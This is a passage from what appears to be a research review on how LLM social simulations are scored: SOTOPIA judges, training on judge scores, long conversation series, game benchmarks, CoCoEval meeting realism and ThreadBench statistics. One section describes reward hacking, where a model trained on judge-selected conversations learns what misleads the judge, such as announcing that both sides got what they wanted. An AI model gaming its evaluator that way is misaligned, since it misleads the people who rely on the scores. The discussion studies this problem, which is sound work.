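| Qwen3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.34 | 2.70 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash with strategy memory | Qwen3.8-Max | 7.22 | 3.12 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash with strategy memory | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.82 | 3.00 |

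The scores don't show that Qwen3.5-Flash is less socially skilled than GPT-4 was in 2023, because the judges and conversation partners differ. Changing the judge alone moved the plain model's goal score by 0.28 points, and by 0.67 on the hard scenarios. Both judges gave higher scores with the memory. On the hard scenarios, however, Qwen3.8-Max scored a rival memory method slightly higher (5.45 to 5.40), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored it lower (4.65 to 4.99). Recent papers also use "hard" for a set of 14 scenarios instead of the original 20 tasks.

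A goal score depends on the partner at least as much as on the judge. In *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 achieved 57.0% of goals on a set of newer scenarios when it talked to the small model Qwen2.5-7B and 78.9% when it talked to a copy of itself. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023. When Llama-2 kept ignoring a question about mutual friends, GPT-4 failed the task too. Goal scores also rise when one model writes both sides, as the comparison of scripts with separate agents showed. A goal score therefore describes a pair of speakers in a particular setup, even though it appears beside one model's name.

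It can also be unclear whether an agent deserves credit for reaching its goal. In one SocialRL conversation, Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster without spoiling the mood. The untrained model, playing Ethan, mostly agrees politely until Benjamin proposes a one-minute limit. Ethan gets his faster game, but his goal score is 0 because the idea came from Benjamin. After training, the Ethan agent suggests a timer, accepts Benjamin's offer of ninety seconds and gets full marks. SOTOPIA defines the goal score as how far the agent achieved its goal, which would allow a higher score for the first conversation. A goal score can therefore measure either the agent's contribution or the result, depending on the judge.

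### Training on the judge's scores

A model that can score conversations can also select training data. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 new social tasks, and agents played out each task as ten pairs of characters. GPT-4 then scored every agent's goal completion, and the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the highly rated conversations. These included conversations between two GPT-4 agents, which Mistral-7B learned to imitate, and Mistral-7B's own best attempts.

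Across all 90 scenarios, the trained model's goal score rose from 5.07 to 7.62, matching GPT-4's. The researchers then asked people to score the hard scenarios as well.

| Goal completion on the hard scenarios | GPT-4 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |
| Trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 |

GPT-4 scored the two agents almost the same, while human raters scored them about one point apart. GPT-4 gave both agents higher scores than the humans did, but the gap was more than twice as large for the model trained on GPT-4's scores. The training was still useful, since human raters also scored the trained model above the original.

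Selecting training conversations by a judge's score can produce such a gap. The score reflects a conversation's real quality plus some error, so the top-rated conversations include a disproportionate number that the judge overrated. A model trained on them learns whatever misled the judge as well as whatever made the conversations good. It might learn, for instance, to announce cheerfully that both sides got what they wanted. Raising a score without doing the task better is usually called reward hacking.

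*Sotopia-RL* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for individual utterances. It argues that the model's gains are not due to reward hacking because they persist when other language models serve as judges and partners. This makes it unlikely that the model learned a trick that works only on GPT-4o. However, language models may share blind spots, and the SOTOPIA-π researchers found the gap between language-model and human scores by having people rate conversations.

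Later training methods use the judge in different ways, and in some the agent learns from the same model that judges it. In *SAVOIR* (2026), the agent first learns from conversations that GPT-4o had with itself. GPT-4o then evaluates the trained agent and, in one of the two test settings, is also its conversation partner. An agent could do well on such a test just by becoming more like GPT-4o. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) uses the combined score on all seven dimensions as the reward at the end of each conversation, so the agent can earn reward by seeming believable or gathering information without getting closer to its goal.

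Wang, Chong and colleagues found that a language-model judge's goal scores can vary even between nearly identical dialogues. Their method therefore has the agent write several candidate replies at each turn and checks how much the judge's scores for them differ. If the scores differ by more than a set threshold, the goal score determines the reward; otherwise, the method rewards the reply that best follows the agent's stated strategy. It also reduces the reward for repeating phrases from the agent's previous turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives the rewards and GPT-4o gives the final scores. Three linguistics graduate students compared the full method with two other training schedules on 50 dialogue contexts and preferred its replies, but they judged single replies, not whether whole conversations reached their goals.

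SocialRL reports the strongest agreement between a judge and people. In an audit of 100 dialogues, its judge's goal scores correlated at 0.93 with human ratings, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 in 2023. Judges have probably improved a good deal. But even with a high correlation across a mixed set of dialogues, a judge could still overrate one agent more than another, as happened in SOTOPIA-π. If scores range widely from 0 to 10, an extra point for every trained agent barely lowers the correlation but is enough to change which agent wins. To detect this, researchers need to compare the judge's average with the human average separately for each agent, before and after training.

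### Forty conversations in a row

Each SOTOPIA conversation starts afresh, whereas people who know each other remember earlier ones. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) linked 40 conversations between the same two characters and gave the agents a memory of all the earlier ones. For example, a character who had already donated to one charity might be harder to persuade when the other character asked for a donation to a second. The experiments covered GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, and people also played the same kind of series against a model.

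When agents had the full text of all earlier conversations as memory, every model's scores for goals and believability fell as the series went on, and GPT-4o's fell the most. Agents confused themselves with the other character, pursued goals from earlier scenes or opened by talking about a previous conversation. People's scores stayed high throughout.

A second experiment suggests that much of the models' difficulty was finding the relevant facts in a very long text, although Goel and Zhu conclude that the models lack social intelligence. They replaced the transcripts with a summary of 200 to 300 words per conversation, covering what happened, which negotiating techniques worked and what the agent had learned about the other character. With these summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored almost perfectly to the end, and Llama 3.1's scores declined much less.

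These near-perfect scores did not show that the agents were using their memories, because they could solve most scenes without them. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five scenes by hand that depended on earlier events. All the models' goal scores dropped sharply in these scenes, while people's did not. Believability scores stayed level, so an agent could remain convincingly in character while failing to use what it should have known. Current models handle long texts better, so their scores may not drop by the same amount.

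Goel and Zhu read through the conversations and found that GPT-4, the judge, overrated believability, mostly late in a series, when the text had grown long. They added a checklist of eight faults, including repeating sentences, copying the other character's personality, stalling and stating one's private goal word for word. Each fault takes five points off the believability score, which cannot go below 0, so two faults reduce a perfect 10 to 0. How steeply believability falls therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty.

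GPT-4 applied the checklist, and a human annotator checked 100 of its decisions on each item. In 17 of 50 conversations where GPT-4 had found that the private goal was not stated, the annotator found that it was. In 17 of 50 that GPT-4 had marked down for an abrupt or irrelevant opening, the annotator saw nothing wrong with the opening. A checklist makes a judge's mistakes easier to locate, but GPT-4 still made many of them.

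### Games with results that a program can check

Some goals can be scored without a judge. *SOTOPIA-S4* includes a hiring negotiation in which each salary and start date is worth a fixed number of points to each side. Job candidates with agreeable personas reached a deal in 95% of runs, and those with disagreeable personas never did. The result is easy to check, but real disagreeable applicants probably do accept jobs sometimes.

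*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) extends the idea to 22 games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolves, in which villagers try to find the werewolves hidden among them. The rules of each game determine the result. Ten models played 4,588 matches against one another in a tournament, and no model was best at everything. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the lowest-ranked overall, came first in three games.

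A checkable result still depends on someone's definition of success. In Sheriff of Nottingham, one of those games, the sheriff can search a merchant's bag for contraband or accept a bribe to let it through. GPT-5-mini searched only 20% of the bags that came with a bribe, while Qwen3-1.7B searched 84%. Accepting a bribe earned the sheriff more gold on average than searching did (3.96 against 3.16), so GPT-5-mini was adding to its own gold. However, a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff, and the player with the most gold wins. Because the game measures success relative to other players, an agent that only tries to increase its own gold will look unskilled.

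Games also allow a direct test of secrecy, the dimension on which GPT-4 agreed least with human raters in 2023. In Chameleon, all the players except one know a secret word. They give clues to show one another that they know it, while the remaining player, the Chameleon, tries to blend in. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but they named it in the later discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. Caught Chameleons guessed the word in 63% of games in which it had been named and 15% of games in which it had not. Some of these leaks may be due to the prompt, which did not warn the other players that the Chameleon could read their messages.

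He and colleagues then used the games to check SOTOPIA's scoring scheme. Qwen3.8-27B read every transcript and scored each player on the seven dimensions. In the 18 competitive games, the researchers compared all 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same game with different rewards. They counted a pair as 1 if the player with the higher reward also had the higher average score, 0.5 if the judge's scores were tied and 0 otherwise. Agreement was 92.5%, compared with about 50% for random scoring. Ranking the ten models by their average score also gave nearly the same order as the tournament, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98.

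The judge could read the outcome in the transcript, however, so the 92.5% shows mainly that it could identify the winner and give that player more points, not that it could have told from the conversation alone who was playing better. Without the goal score, agreement was still 81.0%, but a judge that knows who won may also find the winner more believable. Stronger models may also both talk more convincingly and win more often. He and colleagues could separate these explanations by removing the results from the transcripts and having the judge score them again.

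Agreement on pairs also doesn't show whether a goal score of 7 is too generous, which was the problem in SOTOPIA-π. The games can't test the judge on goals that no rule can settle, such as comforting a friend.

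## Is a coherent conversation a realistic one?

Goel and Zhu's checklist for SOTOPIA conversations penalises agents that repeat a sentence or open abruptly, though people do both in ordinary talk. People also mishear one another, wander off the subject and dodge questions, and they spend part of most conversations clearing up the resulting confusion. Conversation analysts call this "repair", as when someone asks "Sorry, which Tuesday?" A survey of twelve languages found that speakers start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, according to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026).

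Kamoi and colleagues apply this to simulation. If real speakers regularly misunderstand, repeat, interrupt and evade, a good simulation should contain these behaviours about as often as real talk does. A simulated meeting without any of them is unrealistic, however well it reads. On this view, the best consistency score is the score real conversations get, which may be far below 10 out of 10. Their framework, CoCoEval, tests how closely models match real conversations in this respect.

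### Continuing a real meeting

CoCoEval's test set, CoCoEvalBench, has 300 conversations, 50 from each of six sources: product design meetings, academic research meetings, parliamentary committees, a planning commission, debates over video calls and Oxford-style public debates. For each conversation, the researchers chose a starting point at random. The model receives the 30 turns before that point, a one-paragraph summary of everything earlier and a description of the participants. It then writes the next 30 turns for all the speakers. The researchers compare these with the 30 turns that people actually spoke, using averages over many conversations.

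OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the summaries and descriptions and also serves as the judge. It scores each continuation from 1 to 10, separately for consistency and collaborativeness. It also counts the turns that show each of ten behaviours, five inconsistent and five uncollaborative. For example, a participant who assumes that a remote control has buttons, after a colleague has said it only has a touch screen, shows a misunderstanding. A politician who responds to "Will this policy increase taxes?" with "We are focused on supporting working families" is under-answering. Someone who says only "Maybe" when asked whether they agree shows unclear intent.

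About a third of the human material is partly staged. The speakers in the design meetings play assigned roles (*Evaluation-as-Search*, 2026). For the video debates, researchers invited four people to a call and gave them a topic to discuss for about 30 minutes (*Topic-Conversation Relevance (TCR) Dataset and Benchmarks*, 2024). These people really misunderstood and interrupted one another, but they had less at stake than colleagues launching a product.

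### Scores that are too good

The human conversations scored 5.2 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. The researchers then tested models with a plain prompt, which asks for human-like conversation in the style of the history. The table gives the models' consistency scores with this prompt and with two attempts to make them more human-like. It also shows how the scores changed with the number of turns the model wrote per call.

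| Consistency (people: 5.2) | 1 turn per call | 5 turns per call | 30 turns per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 8.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.1, plain prompt | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4, plain prompt | 9.8 | 9.8 | not run |
| GPT-4.1, list of behaviours in prompt | 1.3 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.1, list of behaviours in prompt | 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, list of behaviours in prompt | 1.5 | 1.7 | not run |
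| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on human talk | 5.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

The collaborativeness scores follow the same pattern and never differ from these by more than 0.6 points. The judge may therefore have scored one general impression twice.

The human scores are low partly because of the rubric. A 10 for consistency requires a "logically flawless continuation", and a 10 for collaborativeness requires full agreement among the participants, which opponents in a debate are not trying to reach. But the models continued the same debates and meetings, so the rubric cannot explain why they scored so much higher than people.

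In one design meeting, for example, the real team spends much of its 30 turns on whether people must point a remote control at the television, and whether carpets on the walls would absorb the infrared light. GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns at once. In its version, the team decides on the chip, the buttons and the screen, sets three deadlines, recaps its decisions and closes the meeting, although the researchers had told the model not to end the conversation. The judge marked six of the human turns and one of GPT-4.1's.

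### Asking for faults, or training on them

To make the conversations more realistic, Kamoi and colleagues added the list of ten behaviours to the prompt and asked the models to include them about as often as they occurred in the conversation history. When GPT-4.1 wrote one turn per call with this prompt, its consistency score fell to 1.3, which counts as severe logical failure on the rubric. In one example, the designer and the interface specialist argue turn after turn over whether a fold-out or a sliding part is sturdier, while the rest of the team hardly speaks.

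The overproduction is probably related to how the program calls the model. In the human continuations, the judge found about 5.5 instances of the ten behaviours in 30 turns. A model that writes one turn at a time reads the whole list of behaviours before every turn, and if it acted on the list half the time, it would produce 15 instances. Each instance also becomes part of the history that the model imitates in the next call.

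When the model writes all 30 turns in one call, the list has almost no effect, and GPT-4.1 scores 9.3. The result may be so tidy because a model that writes the whole passage at once can plan where it will end. Writing turn by turn isn't enough on its own, since the plain-prompted models still scored at least 8.2 that way. With the list, GPT-5.1 came fairly close to the human average of 5.2 at one turn per call (4.6) and overshot it at five (6.5). A setting in between would probably match the human average exactly, but it might not work for another model or another kind of meeting.

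Kamoi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,450 human conversations from four of the six sources. When it generated one turn per call, the fine-tuned model scored 5.3 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness, almost the same as the human conversations. The transcripts were less convincing, and in one, six turns in a row consist of "Exactly", "Yeah, that makes sense", "That's right", "Perfect", "Alright" and "Okay".

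### The same average from different behaviour

Simulated and human conversations can have the same average score even when their faults are very different, because different faults can lose the same number of points. Suppose a judge starts at 10 and takes off one point for every awkward turn. A human meeting with one misunderstanding, two evasive answers, one interruption and one digression scores 5. A simulated meeting in which people needlessly repeat one another five times also scores 5, though it has none of the human meeting's faults.

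The judge's counts show that something similar happened with the fine-tuned model. The table gives the average number of marked turns per 30-turn continuation. Both versions of GPT-4.1 wrote one turn per call.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Factual inaccuracy | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
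| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Off-topic response | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Under-answering | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Total | 5.54 | 3.04 | 8.57 |

Repetition and redundancy make up about 20% of the human total and 72% of the fine-tuned model's. The absolute gaps between model and human scores on the ten behaviours add up to 7.2 for the fine-tuned model and 5.7 for the plain prompt, so the fine-tuned model is further from people on this measure even though its average score matches theirs. Without repetition and redundancy, the fine-tuned model is closer, with a total gap of 2.1 against 4.2 for the plain prompt. Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 evade and interrupt more like people do, but it also made the model far too repetitive.

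Some of what the fine-tuned model learned was quite specific. In the parliamentary committees, people under-answered 2.56 times per continuation and the fine-tuned model 2.08 times, while the plain-prompted model never did. The fine-tuned model's repetition was worst in the academic meetings, a source missing from its training data. There it repeated itself or others in 9.0 turns out of 30, compared with 0.57 for people.

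The judge marked about 12 instances per continuation in the video debates and 1.3 in the planning commission's meetings, so there is no single human rate to aim for. The models' agreeableness also has exceptions. In the Oxford-style debates, GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt persisted in disagreement about four times as often as real speakers (1.40 against 0.34).

A benchmark can avoid false matches by comparing the whole profile of scores. *Deep Persona* (2026) proposes a Dialogue Naturalness Score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of scores lies from the human average, allowing for how much people vary on each score and how the scores are correlated. Too much repetition and too little interruption then both count against a simulation, and neither cancels out the other.

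### How reliable are the counts?

All of these figures depend on how well o4-mini recognises the ten behaviours. To check this, five PhD students marked the same behaviours in 1,080 turns from 36 conversations without knowing which ones a model had written. Kamoi and colleagues measured agreement among the students by correlating each student's results with the average of the other four. The table shows five of the ten behaviours.

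| Behaviour | Turns marked by the students (average) | Turns marked by o4-mini | Agreement among the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 33.4 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Unclear intent | 9.8 | 42 | 0.21 |
| Under-answering | 16.8 | 38 | 0.36 |
| Repetition | 18.4 | 23 | 0.37 |
| Misunderstanding | 4.6 | 6 | 0.00 |

The judge marked over four times as many turns for unclear intent as the students did, but only about a third as many interruptions. In the design meeting, it marked "So I think this is the best of two worlds" as unclear, although the designer is plainly recommending an option. If the judge made errors at the same rates across the whole test set, correcting them would lower the human rate of unclear intent from 1.35 to about 0.3 per continuation and raise the rate of interruptions from 0.39 to about 1.1. Unclear intent, the most common human behaviour in the main table, would become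 one of the rarer ones. The finding that the fine-tuned model repeats too much is more reliable, because the judge and the students found similar amounts of repetition.

For some behaviours, the students' annotations are not a firm standard to judge against. Their agreement on misunderstandings was 0.001, which is effectively none. Misunderstandings are hard to spot because a reader has to work out what the speaker thought they had heard, and with fewer than five in 1,080 turns, a single disagreement can change the agreement score a lot. The number of interruptions also depends on who is counting. In an earlier version of the paper, two annotators marked 13.5 on average. The judge's counts are identical in the two versions, so the conversations were probably the same, and the additional annotators must have marked many more.

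The earlier version also reported Cohen's kappa for individual turns, which was 0.25 between o4-mini and the annotators and 0.17 between the annotators themselves. Kamoi and colleagues took the similar values as support for the judge, but the annotators agreed so little that their level of agreement is easy to match.

On the 1-to-10 scores, the five students' ratings correlated with o4-mini's at 0.55 for consistency and 0.59 for collaborativeness, up from 0.30 and 0.38 with two annotators in the earlier version. Averaging more people's ratings reduces individual noise, so part of this rise would have occurred even if the judge had not changed.

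The counts also depend on the judge. On the same 1,080 turns, a version of GPT-5.1 marked 91 for repetition, five times as many as the students did. Claude Opus 4 marked 32 for persistent disagreement, compared with 4.4 for the students and 2 for o4-mini. Kamoi and colleagues chose o4-mini because it agreed best with people. But the students marked only human conversations and those that GPT-4.1 wrote in a single call. For the argumentative and repetitive conversations that models wrote one turn at a time, the counts depend on the judge and on some manual reading by the researchers.

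Before the test, they also had o4-mini remove disfluencies, fillers and "unnecessary repetitions" from the human design and academic transcripts, which recorded every hesitation. Repetition is one of the ten behaviours under study, so this step probably made people look less repetitive than they were. The judge then found no interruptions in the human turns from either source, although *Evaluation-as-Search* describes the academic recordings as full of overlapping speech. The cleaning often deleted incomplete sentences, which are the traces interruptions leave in a transcript. Kamoi and colleagues checked that other models clean the text in much the same way, but only a comparison with the uncleaned transcripts would show how much the cleaning changed the results.

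### Phone calls, voices and simulated offices

Studies with other models and other reference conversations also find simulated talk too smooth. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) compares simulated phone calls with 200 calls from the Switchboard corpus, in which strangers talked about a set topic. In the real calls, conceptual alignment, or how similar each turn is in meaning to the one before, was 0.57 over the first six or so turns on the topic and 0.55 over the next five. In GPT-4's calls, it rose from 0.80 to 0.83. GPT-4's speakers began 24% of their turns with "absolutely" and used 53 words per turn, compared with 14 for people.

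Real callers also said "uh-huh" about once per hundred words, usually as a complete turn that let the other person carry on. The models hardly ever did. When the researchers asked for words such as "oh" and "uh-huh", Claude 3.5 Sonnet began 77% of its turns with "oh" and still rarely used "uh-huh". Kamoi and colleagues got a similar result when they added their list to the prompt. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a simulated user for testing voice assistants, which interrupted 219 times in 346 assistant turns but gave a listener's acknowledgement only 13 times.

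Mayor and colleagues also asked people to judge whether transcripts came from humans or bots. With excerpts of at least 400 words, readers judged the real calls to be human 64% of the time and the simulated ones 29% of the time. With four-turn snippets, the figures were 44% and 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A single agreeable reply is normal, so readers may need to see many in a row before they become suspicious. Vicuna, a small open model, matched the real calls' conceptual alignment and came close to their turn length, yet readers judged its long excerpts to be human only 18% of the time, less often than those of GPT-4 or Claude.

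These models are now old, and Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) got much better results with newer ones in *OSynth*. At the meeting-notes company Otter.ai, they simulated whole organisations to produce test material for note-taking software. Their first drafts had clean storylines, smooth handovers between speakers, closing recaps of who would do what and hardly any topics that someone raised and then forgot. To make the drafts more realistic, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each one with an excerpt from a real meeting and explain which looked synthetic. Claude Opus 4.7 then revised the draft, for up to five rounds. They told it to derail the main topic for at least four turns, have people talk past each other and let the meeting trail off without a recap.

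Twenty-four people who work in meeting transcription then read pairs of excerpts, one real and one simulated. They picked out the simulated one 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They succeeded 80% of the time with a control set that a smaller Claude model wrote without revision. The control differed in both the model and the revision, so how much the revision contributed is unknown. The excerpts were only 150 to 300 words long, and the phone-call study suggests that longer simulated ones would have been easier to spot.

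Even so, the result suggests that models can produce convincingly untidy talk if a judge keeps comparing their drafts with real conversation. This is compatible with the findings of Kamoi and colleagues, who tested single prompts and asked for human frequencies. Porada and colleagues tried only to fool a reader and did not count how often each behaviour occurred. Their choice of judge also mattered. When a Claude model both wrote and judged the drafts, it usually accepted the first version, even with the telltale signs still in it.

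### Agreement that does not fit the speaker

Training a model to be a pleasant assistant may explain some of the excess harmony. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that a friendly model may be a worse simulator because its replies are unrealistically agreeable. If so, agents are likely to agree even when doing so contradicts the opinions they are supposed to hold.

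Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* by first asking each agent how much it liked something, such as remote work or a brand of cola, and how open it was to persuasion. They then paired the agents to talk, and an LLM judge scored how much each pair agreed, from 1 to 5. At first the agents looked human, with agreement averaging 3.76 for pairs with the same preference and 1.90 for pairs with opposite ones.

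The agents failed closer tests. When the researchers told both agents in an opposed pair to take a strong stance, agreement rose by 0.20 instead of falling. Two agents who both loved something scored 4.8 for agreement, but two who both disliked it scored only 2.6, though they had just as much in common. The nine models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the judge may have mistaken the second pair's negative tone for disagreement. *DEBATE* (2025) and *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* both found the same leaning towards agreement in larger discussions, where simulated groups converge more than human ones.

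Mooney and colleagues call this property behavioural coherence, meaning that what an agent does in a conversation follows from what it said about itself beforehand. This is different from the consistency that CoCoEval scores, and a transcript can have one without the other. The conversations read as fluent and in character, so a judge who saw only the text could give them full marks. The researchers saw the contradiction only when they compared the transcripts with the survey.

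## Can statistics tell a simulated discussion from a real one?

Averages can match by accident, as they did for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, so ThreadBench compares whole distributions of scores. Yu and colleagues use statistical tests to look for differences between the scores of real and simulated Reddit threads.

### Twelve measurements of a thread

ThreadBench contains 9,817 real threads from 116 Reddit communities. They cover eight domains: cameras, mobile phones, games, films, TV series, celebrities, news and health. Each thread consists of a post, the comments under it and a record of which comment answers which. An earlier version, *MiroBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues), had 4,292 threads, all about credit cards, laptops, phones, cameras or headphones.

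The 12 metrics fall into four families.

| Family | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Uniformity | Reuse of phrases between comments; similar expressions, even in different words; similarity of meaning |
| Expression | How likely comments are to tell a personal story; how varied their emotions are |
| Tone | Shares of polite, neutral and impolite comments; share of replies that disagree with the comment they answer |
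| Interaction | Average depth of replies; average distance between comments in the reply tree; variation in comment length |

Yu and colleagues print a real and a simulated discussion of the same problem signing in to a streaming service, and this example makes three of the metrics easy to understand.

To measure phrase reuse, a program scores every pair of comments in a thread by how many sequences of up to four words they share, then averages the scores. The simulated thread scores 0.18 and the real one 0.05. Three of the six simulated comments contain the words "If it worked yesterday and now it's suddenly".

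The coefficient of variation again measures how much comment length varies. The simulated comments have 15, 21, 27, 27, 24 and 24 words, with a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of about 4.1, so their coefficient is 0.18. The real thread, which includes both a ten-word remark and a long story about a borrowed account, has a coefficient of 0.79.

A comment's depth is 1 if it answers the post, 2 if it answers a comment of depth 1, and so on. In the real thread, four comments answer the post, a fifth answers one of these, and a sixth answers the fifth, so the average depth is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 6 = 1.5. Every comment in the simulated thread answers the post, so its average depth is 1.0.

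A pass rate gives all 12 metrics equal weight, so it depends on which metrics the researchers chose. In MiroBench, five of the 12 measured toxicity and aggression. ThreadBench replaces them with metrics for emotion, politeness and disagreement. Some metrics also overlap, so a simulator whose comments all make the same point will probably fail two or three of the uniformity metrics for that one fault.

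### How a metric passes

For each domain, a simulator generates 150 threads, and Yu and colleagues draw 150 real threads from a pool they set aside for testing. Each metric gives every thread one number, so average depth, for example, produces 150 scores for the real threads and 150 for the simulated ones.

Two tests then compare the lists. The Mann–Whitney test pairs every simulated thread with every real one, 22,500 pairs in all, and checks whether the simulated thread has the higher score in about half of them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the overall shape of the lists. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each list at or below that score, then finds where the two shares differ most.

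Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both lists came from the same population. A metric passes when both p-values are 0.05 or higher, meaning neither difference is significant. The simulator's pass rate in that domain is the share of the 12 metrics that pass.

The two tests detect different faults. SynthPAI, one of the simulators that Yu and colleagues tested, generated threads about cameras in which comment length typically varied about as much as in real threads, and the Mann–Whitney test found no difference (p = 0.46). But the scores for this variation were spread out differently from the real ones, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did find a difference (p < 0.01).

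As a check, Yu and colleagues compared real threads with other real threads. They drew two groups of 150 from the same domain, 200 times for each metric, and the groups passed both tests in 94.3% of cases. This is about the expected rate, since a test at the 0.05 level wrongly finds a difference about once in 20 comparisons. A perfect simulator would therefore pass about 11.3 of the 12 metrics on average, and would pass all 12 only about half the time if the metrics were independent.

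### What a pass leaves open

Whether a metric passes depends on the number of threads as well as on the simulator. With n threads on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 0.05 level rejects gaps larger than about

1.36 × √(2 / n)

The largest gap that passes is 0.157 with 150 threads a side and 0.050 with 1,500. Suppose that 40% of real threads and 50% of simulated ones have an average depth of 1.5 or less, and that this gap of 0.10 is the largest between the two distributions. The same simulator would pass with 150 threads a side and fail with 1,500, so a developer could raise a pass rate just by generating fewer threads.

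Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if the real and simulated distributions differ at all, the probability of a pass falls towards zero as the samples grow. They also state that a pass does not prove the distributions identical. Treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference is a common error in other fields. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reminds biologists that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but not for it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* points out that a real difference can still produce a non-significant result when there are too few subjects or the data vary too much.

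An equivalence test avoids this problem. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that the researcher first decides on the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large. Anyone who claims that two things are alike must therefore provide evidence for it.

ThreadBench already reports a suitable measure, Cliff's delta. Across all pairs of one simulated and one real thread, it is the share in which the simulated thread scores higher minus the share in which the real one does, with the sign ignored. A value of 0 means that neither tends to score higher, and 1 means that the two sets of scores do not overlap. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.147 as negligible. With 150 threads a side, the uncertainty in delta is about plus or minus 0.11, so the measured value would have to be below about 0.04 to show that the true one is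 negligible. Two groups of real threads often differ by more than that by chance. With 1,500 a side, a measured value of up to about 0.11 would be low enough. A larger sample therefore makes an equivalence test easier for a good simulator to pass, but makes ThreadBench's present test harder.

Equivalence tests can also be too easy to pass. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) examines simulations of how people respond to an intervention. Researchers validate these simulations by checking that the simulated effect is within a chosen margin of the human one. If the human effect is small and the margin is wide, a reference that shows no effect also passes. Shao and colleagues recommend reporting the margin at which this happens beside every such result.

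A similar reference for ThreadBench would be real threads with their comments shuffled among the positions in the reply tree, like the patio sales. By their formulas, 11 of the 12 metrics would not change. Phrase reuse, emotion, politeness and length depend on which comments a thread contains, and depth and distance depend only on the shape of the tree. Only disagreement is computed from a comment together with the one it answers. Shuffled threads would therefore score about as well as real ones, though hardly any reply would make sense. *Towards Realistic Synthetic User-Generated Content* (2024) describes the same gap in earlier measures, which compared topics, content and structure but did not adequately capture whether a sequence of exchanges was realistic. It proposed having a language model judge this.

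### Two simulators that fail almost everything

Yu and colleagues tested two existing simulators and one of their own, each with three language models. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates across the eight domains.

| Metrics passed | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 0–8% | 8–17% | 0–8% |
| SynthPAI | 0–17% | 0–17% | 0–17% |
| ThreadPDG (Yu and colleagues) | 67–92% | 58–100% | 17–42% |

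OASIS, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), simulates a social media platform with up to a million agents. A database stores posts, comments and who follows whom. A recommendation system chooses which posts each agent sees, and 24 probabilities set how likely the agent is to be active in each hour of the day. An active agent reads its recommended posts and picks from up to 21 actions, such as posting, liking, following someone or doing nothing.

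The Reddit version ranks posts by a "hot score" that follows Reddit's published formula:

hot score = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u and d are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed starting date. Because 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 100 more upvotes than downvotes ranks the same as a post made 12.5 hours later with 10 more upvotes than downvotes.

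Yang and colleagues built OASIS to study how content spreads. To validate it, they reran 198 real cases of a post spreading on X. The simulated curves differed from the real ones by about 30% on average, and the simulated chains of reposts were shorter. In a Reddit experiment, agents tended to lower the score of a comment that began with one dislike, whereas people were more likely to raise it. These tests cover reposts and votes, but not whether a comment thread reads like a real one.

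Agents in OASIS can comment on a post and like a comment, but they can't reply to one. Every simulated comment is therefore at the top level, while 46% of real comments in the test threads reply to another comment. OASIS fails the depth and distance metrics in every domain, whichever language model it uses, so it can't pass more than 10 of the 12 metrics without a design change.

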